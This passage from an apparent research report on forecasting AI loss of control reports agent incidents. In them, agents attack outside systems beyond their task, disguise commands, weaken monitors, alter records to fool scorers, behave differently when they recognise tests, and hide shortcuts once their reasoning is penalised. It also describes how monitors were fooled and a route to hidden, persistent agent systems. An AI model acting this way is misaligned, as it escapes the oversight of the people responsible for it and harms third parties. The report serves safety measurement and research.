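Bouke devised both the model and the audit questions, so the audit favours the information the model uses. Some answers also required judgement. When a second reader checked whether the agent could have done its task within its permitted scope, the two readers agreed on only 55% of the incidents, mainly because the reports were unclear. But no evaluation would have had a complete record under any plausible reading of the doubtful answers. Developers could fix much of this with little effort by logging each attempt, whether the environment blocked it, and whether the agent tried to stop.

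### Grading incidents and setting warning levels

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades incidents by severity instead of estimating probabilities. It covers 44 cases from before the summer of 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Each case gets one grade for overreach, or how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and another for deception.

Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They run from staying within the task's bounds, through getting round routine security or monitoring, to resisting people who are investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. This is similar to precursor scoring, because an agent in a higher tier has fewer barriers left to defeat. But the tiers are only a ranking. Nobody knows whether moving up one tier makes a catastrophe twice as likely or 1,000 times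 as likely, so analysts cannot add the tiers up as they do with nuclear scores.

Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. Agents in later incidents did more to evade monitoring. In July, OpenAI's agents disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, though only on a small scale, and in October two agents weakened monitoring.

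The list can't show how common such behaviour is. METR chose 18 of the incidents from its own tests because they were interesting, and most of the rest came from developers' publications. The grader was an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and seven of the incidents involved that same model.

IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a method from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs of an approaching threat. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It also sets criteria for levels of warning.

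| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indicators seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
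| 5 | Fundamental loss of control, with corrective measures failing and harm at scale |

In August, IST put the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents at level 2, which is hard to reconcile with its own criteria. One of the criteria for level 4 is the presence of three indicators, and IST had found three in the UK case alone (unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation). Level 2 or 3 is reasonable if a case must meet all the level 4 criteria, because the incidents were not widespread, but if one criterion is enough, the rating should have been level 4. A scale meant to trigger a response needs to specify in advance how many criteria a case must meet.

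The levels also mostly measure how widespread the signs are, not how close any one incident came to disaster. Agents deleting files at a thousand companies could reach level 4 without coming close to an irreversible loss of control, while a single agent in one laboratory could come much closer and still be rated level 2.

### A trial score for the Hugging Face incident

The nuclear procedure requires a terminal failure and a route to it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the outside investigators, describes a route in which agents set up a hidden system that keeps running without permission inside an AI company. They then weaken the company's monitoring, bring newer models into the group, and gradually take over its operations as staff delegate more work to AI. The terminal failure is the point at which people can no longer regain control.

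In the initiating event, agents given impossible tasks began looking for a way to cheat. The table lists the barriers, the steps that remained, and what is known about each probability.

| Barrier or step | What happened in 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An agent does not join the message board | About 1,200 of tens of thousands joined | Known roughly: 1% to 6% joined |
| An agent on the board refuses to attack | Some refused, but about 700 joined in | Known: about 58% joined in |
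| Isolation holds | It failed in May, and again after the July repairs | Guessable, from attempts to break it |
| Staff act on early signs | A team saw some of the activity in late May, but nobody stopped it | Guessable, from drills |
| A monitor reads the agents' reasoning | OpenAI had not switched it on for this test | Measurable for a repeat |
| Hugging Face detects the intruders | It did, after they had got in | Guessable |
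| A security alert reaches OpenAI's staff | It did, on 19 July | Guessable, from drills |
| Agents set up a hidden, lasting system | Not reported | Missing |
| That system survives attempts to remove it | Not reached | Missing |
| People cannot regain control | Not reached | Missing |

The two known figures come from a single episode in which 700 agents influenced one another. Because the agents acted together, the episode is closer to one event than to 700, so the figures are not reliable rates for the next test.

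Under the nuclear rules, barriers that failed or were absent count as failed, while those that worked are given their usual chance of failing. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that, if the same incident happened again, the chance of staff failing to notice in time would be between 10% and 50%. Suppose also that the chance of agents using that time to set up a hidden system is between 0.1% and 30%, and the chance of that system then surviving and spreading beyond recovery is between 0.1% and 10%. These ranges are invented, and the last two mostly reflect how little is known about those chances.

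Combining them as in the two-diesel example gives a central score of about four in 100,000, with a 90% range from one in a million to one in 600. By the nuclear regulator's thresholds, the incident would be too minor to count as a precursor at the bottom of that range and would be a significant precursor at the top. The top of the range is about 1,800 times the bottom, compared with about 20 times for the Duane Arnold windstorm.

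The exercise shows which measurements would help. The score is uncertain by a factor of about 43 in either direction. Knowing exactly how often staff would miss the activity would reduce that factor only to 39. Knowing to within a factor of three how often agents would set up a hidden system would reduce it to about 15. Researchers could study the setup step in a closed environment, but the final step is much harder to test safely.

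Cotra gives a different kind of score, writing that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. The score describes progress toward a takeover rather than its probability, since a remaining step could still be very unlikely to succeed. METR's earlier list supports some caution. In it, METR judged that keeping a hidden system running against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities agents had shown. But Cotra expected agents to be capable of setting one up within about six months, so a low estimate for that step might soon be out of date.

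OpenAI says that its current monitor would have caught the activity and alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring after studying the incident. A fair test would use an incident that the monitor's designers had not seen.

### Replaying an incident

AI developers can approximately rerun an incident by restoring an agent's transcript to a chosen point, letting the model continue many times, and counting the outcomes. Reactor analysts cannot rerun a storm to see how often the diesel generators would have failed.

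Anthropic did this in a later assessment of its incidents. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, so a barrier seemed to have worked. In replays from that moment, however, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the barrier would usually have failed, at least over that span.

The chance that the model would have stopped after that depends on whether its decisions are independent, which Anthropic does not know. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. The chance could be much lower if a model that carries on once is likely to carry on again.

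The replays also tested possible safeguards. For one, Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending the task if the environment was broken, and promised not to penalise it for using the command. The model always gave up within four turns of its target disappearing. Another safeguard, a reminder to attack only the named systems, stopped Claude Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

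Replays have limits too. The model starts from a transcript that already contains bad behaviour, which may make it more likely to continue behaving badly, and another AI model simulates the outside systems' responses. The results are most useful for comparing safeguards.

Anthropic also ran its monitors on the old transcripts. One type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had wrongly concluded that the internet it had reached was a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. The same false belief caused both the model's restraint and the monitor to fail, much as the operators' false belief about the water level turned a stuck valve into a meltdown at Three Mile Island. Anthropic found that another type of monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

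### Engineering fault or early loss of control?

On one reading, these incidents were ordinary engineering faults. Developers gave persistent agents impossible tasks, left out safeguards they use in their public products, and failed to seal off the test environments. OpenAI found that giving its agents the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in the hacking test more than 100-fold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had exploited mistakes in the set-up of the company's own isolation software, but had never broken through its boundary to reach outside systems. There is no sign that the agents were pursuing any goal beyond completing their tasks or passing their tests.

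On the other reading, they were an early stage of loss of control. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. Some worked for the group even though this hurt their own tests, and many researched ways to alter their own records. They meant to fool an automatic scorer, but people would have read the same records. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

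In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, because Claude had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit possible harm, but not much less likely to continue. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the real internet reliably stopped it from publishing the package there. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning had been biased towards continuing.

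The agents completed the same steps under both readings, but the readings imply different chances that they would complete the rest. An agent whose only goal is to finish a task has less reason to build a hidden system that outlasts the task, though it might still have reason to keep running if it cannot finish in time.

OpenAI has said it does not "have a satisfying explanation" for the October cases. The agents may not have understood why monitoring mattered, or they may have had a tendency to evade it. The company plans paired tests, replays and examination of the models' internal activity. One useful pair of tests would give agents the same job, with a safety monitor as the obstacle in one and equally inconvenient ordinary software in the other. If agents removed each obstacle in about 20% of runs, the problem would be excessive persistence. If they removed the monitor in 20% and the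 other software in 2%, evasion would be the better explanation.

For attacks on outside systems, developers could repair the isolation, give agents a working way to stop, and count the attempts that the environment blocks. If attempts almost disappear, that supports the engineering explanation. If agents keep trying when they know an action is forbidden and can easily stop, the problem lies at least partly in the models. Anthropic's newer models still took harmful actions in about 30% of runs of a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, down from about 80%. But they did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result is ambiguous.

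Outsiders need more access to run such tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigations would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

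## Producing warning signs in tests and extrapolating to rare failures

Developers can replay an incident only after it has happened. They would rather find dangerous failures in testing, but the worst ones may be too rare to appear in any test of practical size. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million (a prompt is the text a user sends). A test of a million prompts would probably miss this failure, but ten billion prompts from the public would trigger it about a hundred times.

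Researchers can estimate the rate of a failure that has never happened if milder events show up in tests. One approach is to measure how close each test came to producing the failure and extrapolate from the closest ones.

### From near-collisions to collisions

Road-safety researchers have done this for two decades. Crashes at any one junction are rare, and people report them inconsistently. In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) estimated how often cars would collide at right angles at junctions with traffic lights, without fitting their model to crash records. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the most extreme values in a dataset.

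The analyst first chooses a measure of closeness to failure. One option is the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one car leaving the spot where two paths cross and another car reaching it. A time of zero is a collision. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* measured these times from video, frame by frame, and found a significant relationship between the counts it obtained and the number of recorded crashes.

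Next, the analyst sets a threshold, such as two seconds, and fits a curve to the gaps shorter than that. The usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution. If *x* is the number of seconds by which a gap falls short of the threshold, then

$$P(\text{shortfall} \ge x) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ sets how quickly shorter gaps become rarer, and the shape ξ sets whether that decline slows (ξ above zero) or speeds up (ξ below zero). When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*x*/σ), and each additional second of shortfall makes gaps rarer by the same factor. Finally, the analyst extends the curve to a shortfall of two seconds, where the cars touch.

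Suppose a camera records 30 gaps under two seconds each week, σ is 0.294 seconds, and ξ is zero. Gaps then become 30 times rarer for each second shorter they are.

| Shape ξ | Expected gaps under one second, per week | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.7 a year |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.7 a year |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | one in 57 years |
| −0.15 | 0.3 | none |

A week of video would not be enough to distinguish these shapes, yet the predictions range from a collision every six weeks to none at all. The analyst needs much more data, or a good reason to assume a particular shape.

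Songchitruksa and Tarko compared their estimates with crash records at twelve junctions, and at seven the estimate fell within the range consistent with the records. This is promising for a method that used no crash data, but the success is modest because analysts normally make such ranges wide enough that a correct estimate would rarely fall outside them.

Unlike the accident triangle, extreme value theory lets analysts estimate a separate ratio of near-collisions to crashes for each junction. Songchitruksa, in *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, criticises the older practice of assuming that the risk is the same at every location. Analysts still have to decide which near-collisions to use. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* uses gaps from 4,189 lane changes to compare the threshold method with block maxima, which keeps only the most extreme event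 in each block of observations.

### Restarting from partial failures

Multilevel splitting is useful when a failure has stages and researchers can restart the system from any of them. It multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(L_1) \times P(L_2 \mid L_1) \times P(L_3 \mid L_2)$$

where *L*₃ is the failure itself.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often an agent in a closed test environment would set up a hidden copy of itself. In 50 of 1,000 runs, the agent finds a gap in the isolation. The developer saves those 50 states and starts 1,000 new runs from them, and in 20 of these the agent obtains a password. The developer then starts another 1,000 runs from those 20 states, and ten end with a hidden copy. The estimated probability of a hidden copy in an ordinary run is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. At that rate, 3,000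 ordinary runs would have had only a 3% chance of producing the failure even once. Under ideal conditions, matching the precision of this three-stage test would take about 600,000 ordinary runs.

An event tree also multiplies probabilities, but often takes them from separate records. Splitting measures each probability on the system itself, after the earlier steps have happened, so it captures dependence between steps. Its weakness is that all the later runs descend from a few early ones. If the 20 states with a password all came from the same trick, the last figure applies only to what happens after that trick. Splitting also ends by producing the failure, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

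### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple version of the problem. Wu and Hilton fed random text to three tiny language models and estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of one) would be the model's top prediction for what came next. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

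Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then gives each result less weight to correct for the search. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the numbers the model computes internally and extends its tail. Importance sampling did better, but they point out that it depends on finding inputs that trigger the output, and extrapolation might still work when the search can't find any.

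In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this ranking was based on estimates Wu and Hilton had adjusted, for every method, using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero.

Parulekar and Liu instead applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal states. Their program repeatedly kept the states that brought the target token closest to being the top choice, varied them, and raised the threshold. The resulting estimates were less biased than those of the best extrapolation method, but more scattered. The extrapolation estimates tended to be too high, which an analyst who fears missing a danger might prefer. Some of the internal states may not correspond to any real text, and the models had at most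 four layers, so the work provides little evidence yet about large models.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied complete answers from larger models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, giving five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

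To avoid taking so many samples, they altered the model's internal numbers to make it less likely to refuse, and sampled from this unsafe version. The estimate for the original model is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version would give answer *x*ᵢ, and *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. If 250 of 500 answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the estimate is one in 10,000. This worked with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. It requires access to the model's internals and a reliable way to recognise harmful answers. Angell and colleagues used AI judges, which make mistakes.

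They also found that a model's chance of complying depends heavily on wording. For one request, an ordinary rephrasing raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

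*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to whole sets of prompts. It measures how close a prompt is to failure by its elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. This can be informative even if nothing bad happens in the test, because a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer is closer to failure than one with a one-in-a-million chance.

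Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it roughly follows a power law:

$$-\log Q(n) = A\,n^{-c}$$

They plotted −log(−log *p*) for each prompt against the logarithm of how rare a score that high was, fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extended it. The table shows an invented example in which *c* is about 0.3, so the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

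| Number of prompts, *n* | *Q*(*n*) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻², or 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^(−0.5), or 32% | Forecast |

A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would most likely find nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that assumed the scores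 followed a bell curve had a larger average error, 2.4 orders of magnitude, and were too low 72% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to loss of control. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points for questions on which no test prompt had made that answer more likely than not. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in less artificial settings.

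The longest extrapolation covered about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would span six. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users' prompts differ from the test prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real users' prompts marked as toxic, forecasting how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, whereas Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high. A likely reason is that Jones and colleagues had an AI model generate all the prompts for each substance from the same kind of instruction, while real users send a few prompts that are unlike the rest.

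Angell and colleagues reported accurate forecasts of the highest risk among new prompts, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 rephrasings of 309 requests and used 30% to predict the highest risk in the other 70%. The second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and contained other rephrasings of the same requests.

### A score for loss of control

A developer worried about loss of control can't measure closeness with a single probability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published a combined score in November 2026. It multiplies three factors, each between 0 and 1:

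$$\text{score} = \text{misaligned motive} \times \text{harmful capability} \times \text{evasion of monitoring}$$

The factors comprise 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, hacking ability and deception, measured with 29 tasks. Thirteen leading models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores combine test accuracy, choices and success rates, so a score of 0.17 doesn't mean a 17% chance of losing control.

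Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts failures in 400 simulated cases, made up of 20 scenarios with 20 variations each. In one scenario, an agent short of memory could shut down a competing program and describe this as routine maintenance. A case counted as a failure if the agent took the dangerous action and a monitor missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. For individual models in individual scenarios, it was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation in failure rates.

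The higher figure, a correlation of 0.84, is impressive but imprecise. It comes from 13 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models also belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the 13 are not independent examples.

The test is also biased towards finding that the score is predictive, because each scenario combines one aspect from each factor and its score uses the same three aspects. A model that deceives in the short tasks is likely to deceive in a longer simulation designed around deception. The result shows that the short tasks can predict behaviour in longer simulations, but not whether either can predict a real loss of control that happens by some other route.

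In some scenarios, the instructions came close to telling the agent to misbehave. One scenario's instructions included hiding a copy of a malicious program before deleting the original. A failure there may reflect obedience to bad instructions more than the model's own tendencies. Failures were also common. Qwen3.5-27B, which Huang and colleagues used to test remedies, failed in 32% of cases. The study therefore doesn't test whether the score can predict failures that happen once in a million runs.

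GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was both the monitor and the judge of whether the agent had done something dangerous. As judge, it was given more information, including what to look for, but any dangerous action it still failed to recognise would not count as a failure.

Some of the inputs are also questionable. For example, one measure of misaligned motive is how often a model asks for clarification about ambiguous requests, although users would usually want it to ask. Averaging can also hide one severe weakness among several mild ones.

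The best evidence that the score identifies real causes comes from an attempt to lower the risk. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B against its three worst motives, and the failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. It fell to 22% when they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion the model was best at. This evidence has the same limits as the original test because it comes from the same 400 cases. A developer could reasonably use the score to decide which models to examine first.

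### A new mechanism beyond the tested range

Every extrapolation assumes that rare failures happen in the same way as milder events. For example, the gaps between cars at a junction mostly reflect alert drivers who misjudge a turn or brake late. A driver who has fallen asleep does not brake at all and may have no near-collisions before the crash, so more video of alert drivers would not reveal that danger.

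Schwarzer and Niekum identify two conditions for a good forecast from the highest scores. The line has to stay straight as far as the forecast goes, and the test has to include the kinds of prompt that will be riskiest in use. They built an experiment in which the second condition usually fails. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, its scores provide no information about the attacks, even if they lie perfectly on a line.

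By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 random prompts can easily miss any kind of prompt rarer than about one in 330. Developers can reduce this problem by searching for unusual kinds of prompt, testing each one separately, and weighting the results by how common each kind is, but they can only test the kinds they think of.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried changing the model so that its failures would be easier to forecast. They trained it to reduce the gap between the forecast risk and that of the riskiest prompts, which cut the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. In one version without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The safeguard was to train the model only to lower a prompt's risk, never to raise it.

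### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of the runs it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95% of tests, testers will measure a rate of one in 2,000, though the rate in real use is one in 100. If the next version recognises 99.5% of tests, the measured rate falls to one in 20,000 and the model appears ten times safer, although its rate in real use has not changed. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

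Huang and colleagues measured some of the abilities this requires. They asked models to work out from data or logs whether they were in training, testing or deployment, and to find a monitoring program among other files. The average score was 0.71. Models can therefore often recognise such situations when asked, but the score doesn't measure how often they do so unprompted in an ordinary test. Models scored much lower, averaging 0.18, at deliberately doing worse, either when observed or to avoid a stated limit.

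Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since some models act more recklessly when they believe nothing is real, as in Anthropic's incidents. Developers can estimate this effect by running each test in two versions, with and without the clues that reveal it is a test. If behaviour changes, they should not extrapolate from the version with the clues. Even if behaviour stays the same, the model may be responding to clues that nobody thought to change.

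Wu and Hilton suggest testing a model on a range of inputs broad enough that anything it might encounter in real use has at least a small probability of appearing. Researchers could then estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour even if only a few inputs trigger it. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a harmless model could never meet it by accident. The idea is sound in principle, but it needs methods that work on much larger models and on long sequences of actions.

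### Indicators that training suppresses

An indicator can also stop working because developers train the model to produce less of it. Google described such a case on 13 October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google reported that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

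Anyone who tracked only the written reasoning would have thought that the problem had more than halved. Counts of near-miss reports are ambiguous in the same way, because a fall can mean fewer events or less reporting. Developers have to identify shortcuts from what the model did, for example by inspecting its code, to know whether it is taking fewer of them or just mentioning them less. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

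Training on a risk score carries the same danger. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, the score depended only on the first token of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password a few words later. They checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model. Before training, it leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. After training, it leaked in none, which is good evidence that training had prevented leaks instead of moving them later in the reply. The longer replies were a fair check because the training had not used them, and they would no longer be one if developers trained on them too.
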